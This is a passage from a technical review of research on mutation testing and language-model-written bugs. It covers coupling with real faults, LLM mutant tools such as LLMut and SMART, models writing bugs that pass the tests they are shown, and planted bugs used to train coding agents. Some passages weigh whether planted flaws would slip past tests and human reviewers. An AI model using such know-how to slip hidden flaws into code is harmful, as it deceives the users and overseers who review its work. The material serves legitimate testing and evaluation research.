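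Fixing the size of the suites often pushes p towards one of these extremes. One of the Java bugs, Closure-100, has 6,068 available tests, of which 23 catch it. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests has about a 0.9²³, or 9%, chance of missing all 23, so about 91% of such suites catch the bug. The highest possible correlation is then 0.56, and Chen and colleagues observed 0.31. With a fifth of the tests, over 99% of suites catch the bug, and the observed correlation drops to 0.12. That correlation is low mainly because almost every suite catches the bug, so it doesn't show that mutants are irrelevant to it.

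Size does not fully explain the correlation, because fixing it did not weaken the correlation for every bug. For Lang-51, a bug that only one test catches, the correlation rose from 0.39 with mixed sizes to between 0.57 and 0.70 with fixed sizes.

I think the reply is right that the low correlations are too distorted to show that mutants hardly matter. The original worry remains, because test suite size can create an apparent relationship where none exists, as in the made-up example. A better approach is to build suites of equal size in different ways and see which catch more bugs. The two sides' results from this comparison are fairly close.

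Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of test suites with the highest mutation scores with all suites of the same size. The difference in how likely they were to catch a bug was statistically significant for 59 of the 68 C bugs but only 138 of the 231 Java bugs. Among the bugs with a significant difference, the top suites were on average 46 percentage points more likely to catch a C bug and 11 points more likely to catch a Java bug.

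Chen and colleagues selected the developers' tests one at a time for the same 231 Java bugs. Until the suite covered all the code it could, choosing tests that ran new code worked at least as well as choosing tests that killed new mutants. Both methods beat random selection. Starting with coverage and then switching to mutants worked best, so mutants helped testers choose better tests as well as more of them.

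### Which mutants resemble the bug

A bug can be coupled to some mutant even if hardly any mutants resemble it. Papadakis and colleagues measured resemblance with the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that two faults cause to fail. About half of the Java bugs had at least one mutant that scored 0.9 or higher, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. Papadakis and colleagues suggest that irrelevant mutants are so numerous that the few informative ones have little effect on a mutation score.

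Much of that irrelevance is unsurprising, since a mutant in a distant part of the program is unlikely to fail the same tests as the bug. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, avoided this problem by mutating only the lines that the fix had changed. They applied 31 operators to 144 Defects4J bugs, producing 32,002 mutants. They also set a stricter standard, counting a mutant as "strongly coupled" only if it failed exactly the tests that exposed the bug, and for the same reasons, such as the same error or unmet expectation.

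About 10% of the mutants met this standard, and 74 of the 144 bugs (51%) had at least one such mutant. Another 9% of the mutants reproduced the bug's failures but also made other tests fail. Although all the mutants were in the right place, 21% didn't compile, 18% passed every test, and 11% failed only tests unrelated to the bug.

The figures from the four studies are easier to reconcile side by side:

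| Study | Real bugs | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | 357 | the bug-exposing test kills a mutant that the old suite missed | 73% of bugs |
| *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* | 1,502 | much the same, for mutants in lines that the fix affected | 70% of bugs |
| Gay and Salahirad | 144 | a mutant fails exactly the same tests for the same reasons | 51% of bugs, 10% of mutants |
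| Papadakis and colleagues | 299 | a mutant has an Ochiai coefficient above 0.5 | about 1% of mutants |

The first two measures are also generous because they check only whether a test that catches the bug also kills a mutant. Someone who uses mutants to guide testing needs to know the reverse, whether tests that kill the mutant also catch the bug. Chen and colleagues propose measuring this directly with "probabilistic coupling", the share of tests killing a mutant that also catch the bug. If two tests kill a mutant and only one of them catches the bug, the coupling is 0.5, and a tester who aimed to kill the mutant would have an even chance of missing the bug.

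Gay and Salahirad also ranked the operators by scoring their mutants from 0, for those that don't compile, to 10, for strong coupling. The median mutant scored 2. The top two operators had medians of 10, but they produced only 2 and 18 mutants, all in the same mathematics library, so their ranking means little. Among operators with hundreds of mutants, the best two had medians of 6. One inserts logical operators such as "not" into conditions, and the other makes a function return a different variable or call a different method. Operators that replace one comparison with another scored 4, and those that replace one arithmetic operation with another scored 2.

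The share of mutants that were strongly coupled also varied by program, from fewer than 1% in the Closure compiler to 14% in two of the other programs. Closure has code that checks the data it works on, and these checks caught many of the mutants. As a result, the mutants caused many more test failures than the real bugs did, often for different reasons. The same kind of mutation may therefore be realistic in one program and crude in another.

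### Why unlike code can fail the same tests

Few of these mutants look like the bugs they match. Gay and Salahirad note that most mutants change one line, while real bugs often involve several lines and need complicated fixes. A mutant can still fail the same tests as a real bug because tests check only the code's output.

Suppose a shop's program should refund the delivery charge when a parcel arrives late, but the programmer forgot to write the ten lines that do this. In the correct program, those lines sit inside a condition, "if (daysLate > 0)". A mutant that changes the condition to "if (false)" skips all ten lines, so it behaves exactly like the program without them, and the same tests expose both faults. Similarly, in the mathematics library, inserting a single "not" into the repaired code for a real bug made a function return at the same wrong point as it had before the repair.

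Artificial faults can resemble real ones in the internal states they cause as well as in their output. In a 1996 experiment by Daran and Thévenod-Fosse, which Papadakis and colleagues summarise, real faults also caused 85% of the incorrect internal states that mutants caused in a C program. That program had only about 1,000 lines and 12 real faults.

Two faults can be coupled without behaving identically, however. A test that kills a mutant has reached the mutated line and checked an output that depends on it, which is much of what a test must do to catch a real bug nearby. The Google data fit this explanation. In more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. Whether a mutant survived seems to have depended mostly on how well the tests checked that line, and much less on how the mutation changed it.

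This also explains where coupling is weakest. If a bug appears only for one accented letter, or only when a product overflows, a test that runs the faulty line and checks the output will still miss the bug unless it uses the right input. An ordinary mutant in the same line usually produces wrong results on many inputs, so a test can detect it without triggering the bug.

Coupling is therefore a good reason to use mutants for grading tests. A surviving mutant often marks a place where a real bug could survive too, even if the mutant looks nothing like a real bug. But coupling doesn't imply that a mutant would fool a reader. Like the disabled check in Garg and colleagues' example, the "if (false)" in the shop's program is something odd that a reader could notice, while the missing lines leave nothing odd to see.

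The hand-seeded faults show that a flaw can also look simple and still be hard for tests to catch. Just and colleagues quote the faults' creators, who described most of them as changes to single lines and many as "simple mutations or missing code". Yet they were much harder for tests to catch than ordinary mutants. The 2005 experiment measured only detection by tests, so it is unknown whether the faults were also harder for people to see.

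## Language models as writers of test faults

Rule-based tools struggle to produce certain kinds of faults, such as a call to the wrong method or code that implements the wrong algorithm. A language model has more freedom because it was trained on a great deal of code and can use the variables and functions around the line it is changing. Since 2023, researchers have studied whether this makes model-written mutants more like real bugs, nearly always by comparing which tests fail.

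### Early attempts at realism

Before language models could do this work, researchers used records of past bugs to make planted faults realistic. *IBIR* (Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2020) used the text of a bug report to find the relevant code, then planted faults there by applying common repairs in reverse. With 100 planted faults for each of 157 real ones, IBIR produced a fault coupled to the real one in 36% of cases, compared with under 1% for ordinary mutants. The median similarity to the real fault was 0.58 for IBIR and 0.0 for ordinary mutants. Some of this gap reflects location, because the ordinary mutants were placed at random across the project, but IBIR also did better when both methods were restricted to the same class.

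Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, instead used a language model to write bugs intended to be hard for machine-learning systems to detect or repair. A repair system fixed 28% of the bugs from their tool, BugFarm, compared with 36% and 49% of the bugs from two older tools. The 97 participants in a study also had more trouble deciding whether BugFarm's surviving mutants were buggy or equivalent. Participants were asked about each mutant directly, so the study didn't test whether they would overlook a bug. Ibrahimzada and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim that their bugs are hard for tests to catch.

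*LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024) generates mutants for ordinary mutation testing. It removes a small piece of a JavaScript program, such as a condition or an argument, and asks a language model for faulty replacements. In a library that compresses folders, the model made some code wait for an "end" event instead of a "close" event. Programmers often make this mistake, and the code may then never run. The standard rule-based mutation tool for JavaScript has no rule that would produce this change.

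Tip and colleagues also used LLMorpheus to mutate four programs near the repair of a past bug. In each case, it either recreated the bug exactly or made the same tests fail. Four bugs are too few to give a success rate, and a much larger comparison provides more useful evidence.

### A comparison on 851 real bugs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, generated more than 700,000 mutants for 851 real Java bugs. Of these bugs, 605 came from Defects4J, a collection of open-source bugs that many earlier studies used, and 246 came from ConDefects, a set of faulty solutions to programming-contest problems. For each bug, they started from the fixed program and inserted mutants within three lines of where the bug had been.

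They compared two rule-based tools (PIT and Major) and two older learned tools with three ways of prompting language models. Two of the three were BugFarm and LLMorpheus. The third, LLMut, was their own prompt, which shows the model six examples of real bugs and asks for about one mutant per line of code. They used several measures:

- **Real-bug detection rate:** the share of bugs for which the tests that expose the bug also kill at least one mutant.
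- **Coupling rate:** the share of mutants that have at least one failing test in common with the bug.
- **Average Ochiai coefficient:** the similarity of each mutant's failing tests to the bug's, averaged over the mutants for each bug and then over all bugs.
- **Diversity:** how many new kinds of code element the mutants introduce, such as method calls or type conversions, and how many edits separate a mutant from the original.

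The name "detection rate" is misleading, since nobody detects a bug in this experiment. The measure also gives a tool full credit for a bug even if only one of the 100 mutants it writes qualifies, when its coupling rate for that bug may be as low as 1%. Even the coupling rate requires only one shared failing test, which is looser than the usual definition of coupling.

These are the results for the rule-based tools and a selection of the models:

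| Tool and model | Real-bug detection | Coupling rate | Average Ochiai | Mutants that compile | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT (rules) | 40% | 24% | 0.23 | 100% | 0% |
| Major (rules) | 67% | 39% | 0.36 | 97% | 0% |
| BugFarm with DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 48% | 0.18 | 78% | 5% |
| LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 | 69% | 52% | 0.26 | 68% | 7% |
| LLMut with GPT-4o | 90% | 51% | 0.56 | 76% | 8% |
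| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 51% | 0.60 | 78% | 8% |
| LLMut with StarChat-β | 39% | 34% | 0.22 | 16% | 13% |

Neither a capable model nor a good prompt is enough by itself. LLMut did best with DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from December 2024, reaching 91.1%. With StarChat-β, a much smaller and older model, the same prompt did worse than PIT. BugFarm also used DeepSeek-V3 but detected fewer bugs than Major did.

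The paper's abstract gives a wider gap, 76% for language models against 44% for rule-based tools. Elsewhere the paper gives a rule-based average of about 42%, weighted by the number of mutants each tool made. PIT made 94% of those mutants, so the average is nearly PIT's own score. Major scored higher than PIT, and the best model scored 24 percentage points higher than Major.

A tool with more mutants has more chances to match a bug, so Wang and colleagues also compared the tools on equal numbers of mutants, drawing 11,397 at random from each. LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 still scored 89% and Major 69%, so LLMut's advantage on this measure doesn't come from the number of mutants.

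The average Ochiai coefficients are harder to trust. A mutant that shares no failing test with the bug scores zero, so an average over all mutants can't be higher than the coupling rate. Yet LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 has an average of 0.60 and a coupling rate of only 51%. Averaging by bug could explain some of the difference. But the average dropped to 0.39 in the equal-numbers comparison, which kept about a third of this tool's mutants. Random sampling should barely change an average, and few bugs can have lost all their mutants, because the detection rate hardly moved. The published figure may therefore depend partly on how many mutants each bug had, as the highest score among a bug's mutants would.

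### Closer matches, but also cruder mutants

The strictest comparison, which counts only mutants that fail exactly the same tests as the real bug, favours language models much less. Wang and colleagues found that 10.1% of PIT's mutants and 9.6% of Major's met this standard, close to the 10% that Gay and Salahirad found for rule-based mutants. The figure was 11.8% for LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3, 11.2% for LLMut with the same model and only 6.8% for LLMut with GPT-4o.

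Most of the models' higher coupling rate comes from mutants that fail some of the tests that the bug fails, but also fail tests that the bug passes. About a third of LLMut's mutants were of this kind, compared with 22% of Major's and 7% of PIT's. These mutants overlap with the bug partly because they break more of the program.

Existing tests killed about 75% of the mutants that LLMut wrote with DeepSeek-V3, but only 52% of Major's. Tests killed even more of the mutants that BugFarm wrote with DeepSeek-V3, at 79%, the highest share of any tool, although BugFarm's mutants were meant to be hard for learned detectors. This shows that bugs that are hard for one kind of checker to detect can be easy for another.

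Model-written mutants are more varied. With DeepSeek-V3, LLMut introduced 49 new kinds of code element, while Major introduced two. The six examples in the prompt contained only one new kind, so the model wasn't simply copying them. Some mutants also depend on the meaning of names. In one charting program, the model apparently inferred from the variable name "rightBlock" that there was a matching "leftBlock", and swapped one for the other. The test that exposes the real bug didn't catch this change.

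The mutants are varied, but the typical one is not sophisticated. The most common new element in every model's output was a fixed value, as when "a > b" becomes "true". With DeepSeek-V3, fixed values made up 44% of the new elements in LLMut's mutants. A condition that is always true is unusual in a finished program, so a reader might well notice it.

Survival can be misleading as well. For each tool, the researchers examined about 95 surviving mutants by hand, set aside the equivalent ones and worked out why the rest had survived:

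| Tool and model | Tests never ran the code | Code ran, but the program's state stayed correct | State went wrong, but no test noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 46% | 33% | 22% |
| LLMut with GPT-3.5 | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 19% | 27% |
| LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 57% | 18% |

Four out of five of GPT-3.5's surviving flaws were in code that no test ran, where even a crude change would have survived. Only the last two columns contain flaws that tests reached but missed, as they would miss the postage fault if none used a parcel of exactly 1,000 grams. LLMorpheus produced many of these, even though its detection rate was well below LLMut's.

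### The cost in unusable mutants

Models also produce more unusable mutants. On average, about 67% of their mutants compiled, compared with 99.9% for the rule-based tools. In a sample of compilation failures from GPT models, the most common cause was a call to a method that didn't exist (27%), followed by broken code structure, such as unmatched brackets (23%). Another 9% of the models' output repeated the original code or an earlier mutant, which the rule-based tools never did.

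Programs can remove both kinds of waste, but a person has to identify equivalent mutants. Two of the researchers checked samples of about 96 compiling mutants from each tool. They found one equivalent mutant from PIT, two from Major, between three and six from most of the model-based setups, and ten from StarChat-β. Apart from StarChat-β, the differences are too small to rank the tools with confidence.

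Of every 100 mutants LLMut generates with DeepSeek-V3, about 78 compile and about 70 remain after duplicates are removed. Six of the 96 sampled mutants were equivalent, so roughly 66 of the 100 are real, distinct faults. The same calculation for Major, which is rule-based, gives about 95. Major is also faster, taking 0.08 seconds per mutant, while the models took between 1.3 and 9 seconds.

Equivalent mutants make up a larger share of survivors than of all mutants, because tests remove many of the real faults and none of the equivalent mutants. In hand-checked samples of survivors, 12 of 95 from LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 were equivalent, against 4 of 96 from Major. Tip and colleagues found that 20% of surviving mutants written by an older model, CodeLlama, were equivalent. A set of model-written flaws collected by keeping whatever passes the tests will therefore include a fair number of harmless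 changes.

### The same method at 91% and 58%

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, introduces a technique called SMART. SMART shows the model past bugs in similar code, divides long methods into smaller pieces, and uses models fine-tuned on 13,760 mutants that were coupled to real bugs. The researchers tested it on 1,991 bugs, 701 from Defects4J and 1,290 from ConDefects.

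The paper reports a real-bug detection rate of 92.61% and an average Ochiai coefficient of 0.38 for SMART, compared with 57.86% and 0.26 for LLMut. LLMut had scored 91.1% in the earlier study.

The two LLMut figures come from different studies and are calculated differently. The earlier figure, 91.1%, is the result for the best of seven models, with mutants planted close to the known bug. The later figure, 57.86%, is an average over six models, only one of which was in the earlier study. The later study also used a different selection of bugs and allowed mutants anywhere in the affected method. Its average gives more weight to models that produced more mutants, and those models tended to do better. If every model and every bug counted equally, LLMut's average would be about 40%.

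GPT-4o is the model that both studies used, so its results show how much the setup matters:

| Setup with GPT-4o | Defects4J bugs | ConDefects bugs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMut near the bug (earlier study) | 92% | 85% |
| LLMut on the whole method (later study) | 30% | 7% |
| SMART without the extra training (later study) | 89% | 79% |

GPT-4o's result is lower in the second row than in the first largely because, in the later study, it returned only 14% of the mutants the researchers requested for Defects4J and 6% for ConDefects. The ConDefects total was 1,900 mutants for 1,290 contest bugs, or fewer than two per bug, so most bugs had little chance of a match. The mutants it did return were about as good as SMART's by another measure. On ConDefects, 63% of GPT-4o's mutants were coupled to the bug under either method.

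A single percentage therefore can't represent a model's ability to write realistic faults. GPT-4o went from 7% to 79% with a different setup and no further training, so someone who had seen only the 7% might have concluded that it couldn't do the job. A low score is weak evidence of what a model could do if it tried, until evaluators have checked that the model produced enough usable attempts.

The later study also suggests that size matters less than the earlier results implied. With SMART, a version of DeepSeek with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) reached 93% on Defects4J and 96% on ConDefects. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 93% and 95%. Under LLMut, the same two models had reached 25% and 78% on Defects4J. Small models are cheap to run and anyone can retrain them, so this skill isn't confined to the largest developers.

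SMART improved the individual mutants much less than it improved the detection rate. Its overall coupling rate was 55%, compared with 53% for LLMut. The average Ochiai coefficient was far below 1, at 0.27 to 0.29 on Defects4J and 0.41 to 0.51 on ConDefects, depending on the model. A mutant that fails ten tests would score 0.3 if it shared three of them with a real bug that also fails ten. An average of 0.3 can also come from a few close matches and many complete misses. That better describes Defects4J, where more than half of SMART's mutants shared no failing test with the bug.

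The higher averages on ConDefects may be partly due to its smaller test suites, which have about 26 tests each, compared with about 250 on Defects4J.

### Have the models seen these bugs before?

The Defects4J bugs date from 2006 to 2019, and both the faulty and the repaired code are public. A model's training data may include this code, in which case the model could reproduce a known bug from memory instead of inventing a realistic one.

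Wang and colleagues included ConDefects for this reason. Its bugs date from March to June 2024, after the training data of most of their models ended but before the release of DeepSeek-V3. LLMut with GPT-4o detected 92% of the Defects4J bugs and 85% of these newer ones. The drop probably occurred because the contest bugs were harder to match, rather than because of memorisation, since the rate for Major, which applies fixed rules and isn't trained on data, fell further, from 71% to 56%.

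The researchers also counted mutants identical to the real bug. GPT-4o with LLMut produced 63 on Defects4J and 25 on ConDefects, while Major, a rule-based tool, produced 22 and 92. Major's high count on the 2024 bugs in ConDefects shows that exact matches can arise without memorizing the bugs, presumably because many contest mistakes are errors in a single symbol.

In the SMART experiments, the proportion of exact matches was about 2% to 2.6% on Defects4J and under 0.3% on ConDefects. Given these checks, wholesale copying is unlikely, but they can't detect a model that remembers roughly where a bug was, or what kind it was, and writes a similar one. In the earlier study, the setup already gave every tool the bug's location.

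### Changing the description instead of the code

Most of these mutants alter a line or two of finished code. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) instead replaces one word or number in the description of what the program should do, then has a model write a program to match. In one example, the description asks for the values at even positions in a list to be sorted. Changing "even" to "odd" gives a complete, tidy program that sorts the wrong values.

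This resembles a programmer misreading a requirement, a kind of fault that mutation rules mostly miss. About 91% of the resulting programs compiled. They differed from the originals by about 69 tokens on average, compared with about one for mutants from µBERT, a tool that replaces individual symbols using an older language model. Hamidi and colleagues report that 55% of the new mutants were not subsumed by traditional ones, meaning that tests that catch the traditional mutants wouldn't necessarily catch them.

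The evidence is thin, however. The experiment covered only 29 small programs, took all its "traditional" mutants from µBERT, and did not compare the mutants with real bugs. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the programs came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. The results show that these mutants differ from the usual kind, but not that they are more realistic.

The experiment also compared, on a small scale, planted and natural flaws from the same model. Hamidi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write ten programs from each *unchanged* description, so any faults in those programs were unintended. The faulty ones failed about 46% of the tests on average, and those written from altered descriptions failed about 47%. By this measure, the planted flaws were about as conspicuous as the natural ones. The similarity is only suggestive, because the researchers kept only problems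 on which the model had written at least five faulty programs, and some of the paper's other averages are hard to reconcile with its counts.

### When the model can see the tests

In all the main experiments so far, the model wrote its mutants without seeing the tests. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the tests to the prompt as background, which made little difference. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write bugs that would pass the tests they were shown.

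They used 542 short Python problems, each with a few basic tests and a much larger set of extended tests that the models never saw. A mutant succeeded if it passed every basic test and failed at least one extended test, which proves that it was a real flaw. Each model wrote one mutant per problem. These are the success rates for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for mutmut, a rule-based tool:

| | HumanEval (164 problems) | MBPP (378 problems) |
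|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests visible | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Seeing the tests helped all five models, but by very different amounts. The rate for GPT 4.1 Mini, the weakest, rose only from 5.5% to 31.7% on HumanEval. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better when it had up to three attempts and could learn why one had failed, reaching 98% on HumanEval with the tests visible and 84% with them hidden. Its single-attempt rate with hidden tests had therefore greatly understated what it could do without seeing them.

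The per-mutant success rates exaggerate the gap between Gemini and mutmut, because mutmut wrote about 17 mutants for each HumanEval problem while Gemini wrote one. In total, mutmut produced 126 successful mutants on HumanEval and Gemini produced 144. Gemini's advantage is that very few of its mutants fail.

Passing the basic tests was also fairly easy, since HumanEval has fewer than eight per problem and MBPP has three. A fault that affects 20% of inputs has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing three random tests. The successful mutants often had faults of about that size. When the models could see the tests, the typical successful mutant failed between 10% and 30% of the extended tests. Kiele and colleagues found no clear difference in subtlety among these mutants, those written without the tests and those from mutmut. The models had learned which inputs these particular tests didn't cover,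 and a fault can avoid a few known tests while still affecting many other inputs.

That comparison leaves out the mutants that also passed the extended tests, which include some of the subtlest flaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 65 such mutants when it could see the basic tests. One author read them all and classified 49 as real edge-case bugs, nine as equivalent, and seven as ambiguous because the problem didn't define the right answer. One problem, for example, is to count how often one piece of text occurs inside another, and even the extended tests don't include an empty piece of text. Another is to merge several dictionaries, but the problem doesn't specify what should happen when they share a key, so a mutant that changes this behaviour isn't clearly wrong.

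If the 49 count as successes, about 91% of Gemini's mutants were real flaws that passed the basic tests. The 49 are unusual evidence because a reader caught them when no available test did. But one person made these judgements without an independent check, already knowing that each program was supposed to contain a bug.

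## Bugs made by models to train coding agents

The mutants in those studies were meant for checking test suites. The bugs that developers plant to train coding agents sit in whole software projects instead of short functions. They also let researchers compare bugs that a model planted on purpose with bugs that it made by accident, which Hamidi and colleagues could do only on a small scale.

### Why developers need bugs in bulk

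Real bugs are good training material for coding agents, but usable ones are scarce because each needs a working copy of the project from when the bug was present, a clear report of the problem, and tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. SWE-bench, the best-known collection, has 2,294 problems from Python projects. People checked 500 of them to make SWE-bench Verified, which most of the studies below use as their sample of real bugs.

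Planting bugs is much cheaper. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made about 50,000 bugs in 128 Python projects for $1,360 and roughly 20 hours of one author's work. Most later projects follow much the same procedure:

1. Set up a project whose tests mostly pass.
2. Have a model or a fixed rule change the code.
3. Run the tests, and keep the change only if at least one test that used to pass now fails.
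4. Show a model the change, a failing test and its output, and have it write a bug report like one from a user.
5. Give an agent the faulty project and the report. The repair counts if the tests pass again.

The share of bugs that the agent repairs is the solve rate.

Developers also need a continuing supply of new bugs, because a model learns little from bugs it always or never repairs. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusted the practice tasks until the model succeeded in about half of its attempts, and added new tasks as it improved. After training on about 1,500 artificial tasks, the model, which has only 4 billion parameters, solved 61.5% of SWE-bench Verified.

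### Deliberate and accidental bugs

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) suspected that bugs made on request don't resemble those that arise in ordinary work. They had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produce both kinds in the SWE-smith projects. To get planted bugs, they told the agent to introduce a bug. To get natural ones, they told it to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything, then collected the cases where it broke something anyway.

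Three models then tried to repair the bugs. The table also gives their solve rates on SWE-smith's bugs and on R2E-Gym, a collection made by reversing human developers' edits.

| Repairing model | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

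Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both scored 13 to 14 percentage points lower on the accidental bugs than on the deliberate ones. Sonwane and colleagues describe the accidental bugs as the hardest for all three models, but in their figures GPT-4o did better on the accidental bugs than on the deliberate ones.

GPT-4o's low rates may partly reflect trouble with the tools, not just the difficulty of the bugs. BugPilot used the R2E-Gym tools. Kim and colleagues found that replacing these tools with simpler ones raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 8.3% to 37.2%, while a larger model scored 66.5% with either set.

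### The size of the patches

The accidental bugs also came in much larger patches. A patch is the set of edits that turns the working program into the faulty one.

| Average per bug | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Length of patch in tokens | 435 | 4,376 |
| Lines of code | 14.5 | 206.5 |
| Lines of documentation | 5.8 | 233 |
| Existing files edited | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| New files created | 0.1 | 2.4 |

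About half of the lines in an accidental patch are documentation, but the code alone is still 14 times as long as the code in a deliberate patch. Some of the difference was intended, since the instructions called for a complex feature with related changes in different files.

A large change could be harder to repair for two reasons. The agent has to search about 200 lines of new code for whatever made the test fail, and the change may break several things at once. An agent with a 90% chance of repairing each of ten separate faults would repair all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even though each fault is easy to repair on its own.

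Other evidence suggests that a task's size strongly affects how often agents solve it. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) predicted average solve rates on eight public coding benchmarks from the size of the projects, the links between their files and the size of the required patch. Their formula explained 95% of the variation, and patch size had the largest weight. Eight benchmarks are few for a formula with four fitted numbers, but when the researchers predicted each benchmark from the other seven, the error averaged only about five percentage points. They also planted bugs in machine-learning projects, where the best solve rate fell from 95% with one bug per project to 9% with 23 to 60 bugs.

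Patch size alone can't explain how hard the bugs in BugPilot were to repair, though. SWE-smith's patches were longer than the deliberate ones, averaging 598 tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4 repaired more of SWE-smith's bugs.

A year later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, compared deliberate and accidental bugs again, with newer models and the same target files for each method. They included a second kind of accident from SWE-smith, in which a model rewrites an existing function without seeing the original code and without anyone asking for a bug. These are the solve rates for bugs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote:

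| Repairing model | Deliberate edit | Rewritten function | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9% | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.8% | 25.1% | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57.8% | 47.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 64.0% | 56.3% | 62.1% |

The new-feature bugs were clearly harder than the deliberate ones for only one of the four agents. But all the new-feature percentages are multiples of 1/29, so there may have been only 29 of these bugs. That would be too few to detect a 13-point gap reliably.

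The rewritten functions support BugPilot's conclusion better. All four agents repaired fewer of them than of the deliberate edits, by 8 to 12 points, and the same was true in seven of eight further comparisons with bugs from two other models. However, rewrites are also longer, with a median of 24 changed lines in SWE-smith, compared with three for deliberate edits.

Accidental bugs therefore seem somewhat harder to repair, but it's unclear whether being accidental contributes to this. Finding out would require comparing deliberate and accidental bugs with patches of similar size.

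### Bug types and outdated tests

Sonwane and colleagues also argue that accidental bugs are realistic because they come in the same variety as human ones. They had a model sort bugs from each collection into ten types, such as faulty logic or a missing import. SWE-smith's bugs leaned heavily towards faulty logic. Most of the deliberate bugs fell into two types, errors in keeping track of a program's state and errors in copying or altering shared data. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly, much like the human ones in R2E-Gym and SWE-bench.

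The deliberate bugs clustered in these two types mainly because the agent followed its instructions. The instructions had suggested some kinds of bug, and most of these belonged to the same two types. Different suggestions would probably have produced a different cluster, so reviewers can't rely on this one to know where to look for planted flaws.

The sorting is also questionable. The paper's example of the copying type is a report about Pygments, a program that colours code to make it easier to read. One Pygments test fails whenever the contrast of a colour scheme *improves*, to remind developers to update a stored value, and it failed because the contrast had improved. The failure doesn't involve copying data, and it's hardly a bug.

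Another example comes from Faker, a library that generates made-up names and addresses. One of its tests compares the library's modules with a fixed list, which no longer matched because the library now had an extra module for technology. A human developer who added a module would normally update the list in the same change.

These are only two of the nine examples in the paper, and they may not be typical. They do show that a failing test doesn't guarantee a real flaw, because a new feature may be supposed to change the behaviour the test expects. Deliberate edits to finished code mostly avoid this problem, because the old behaviour is still the intended one. Some accidental bugs may have been hard to repair because the "repair" meant undoing a sensible change.

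The training results are more indirect evidence that accidental bugs are realistic. If they resemble real bugs, practising on them should help an agent fix real bugs more than practising on deliberate ones does. A 32-billion-parameter model that had already trained on other bugs scored 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Further training on 1,200 successful repairs of accidental bugs raised its score to 51.9%, while the same amount of training on deliberate bugs left it at 49.9%. The two-point gain is only ten problems out of 500, and a 14-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly after training on accidental bugs, from 41.1% to 40.4%.

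Yang and colleagues found a similar difference in an earlier experiment with a smaller model. The model reached 8.8% after training on repairs of rewritten functions and 5.7% after training on repairs of deliberate edits. But it reached 8.6% after training on bugs generated by fixed rules, which suggests that bugs can be useful for training without closely resembling natural ones.

### Learning from real repairs

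The new-feature method, which waits for a model to make mistakes, used about 2.3 million tokens per bug in Chen and colleagues' experiments, over 100 times as many as their own method. Their method, SWE-at-Scale, trains a model to imitate real bugs directly. They collected 13,407 past bug fixes from 688 projects and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to turn the repaired code back into the faulty code. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes a change in words and another model writes the code.

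To measure realism, three software engineers with at least three years' experience compared artificial bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified. They saw a report and a patch for each bug and chose the one they would be more likely to meet in real software development, with the majority deciding each comparison. If the engineers couldn't tell the two kinds apart, they would choose the artificial bug about 50% of the time. They chose it in 55.9% of comparisons for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. The highest rate for rewritten functions was 51.8%, and the rates for deliberate edits were substantially lower.

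These results are better read as showing that the artificial bugs seemed more typical than real bugs, not that they were more realistic. Real bugs are often peculiar to one library and its users, while a model that has learned from thousands of repairs may tend to produce common mistakes. Looking typical is still useful evidence, since a reviewer is unlikely to find such a bug suspicious. But it doesn't show that the artificial bugs are distributed like real ones, as Offutt and Hayes's definition of realism would require.

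The size of the preference is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues don't report how many comparisons the engineers made. With 100 comparisons, chance alone would produce a result of at least 56% about one time in seven, and at least 61% about one time in 50. More comparisons would reduce this uncertainty, but they would still reflect only three people's opinions.

Another problem is that a model wrote the reports for the artificial bugs, while people wrote the reports for the real bugs. The engineers judged each report together with its patch, so a clear, generic report could have made an ordinary patch look more typical. This can't be the whole explanation, because deliberate edits also came with model-written reports and did much worse. The comparison would have been fairer if one model had rewritten all the reports. The researchers also removed trivial changes by hand, so some of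 the realism may come from this filtering, as did some of the difficulty of the hand-seeded faults of 2005.

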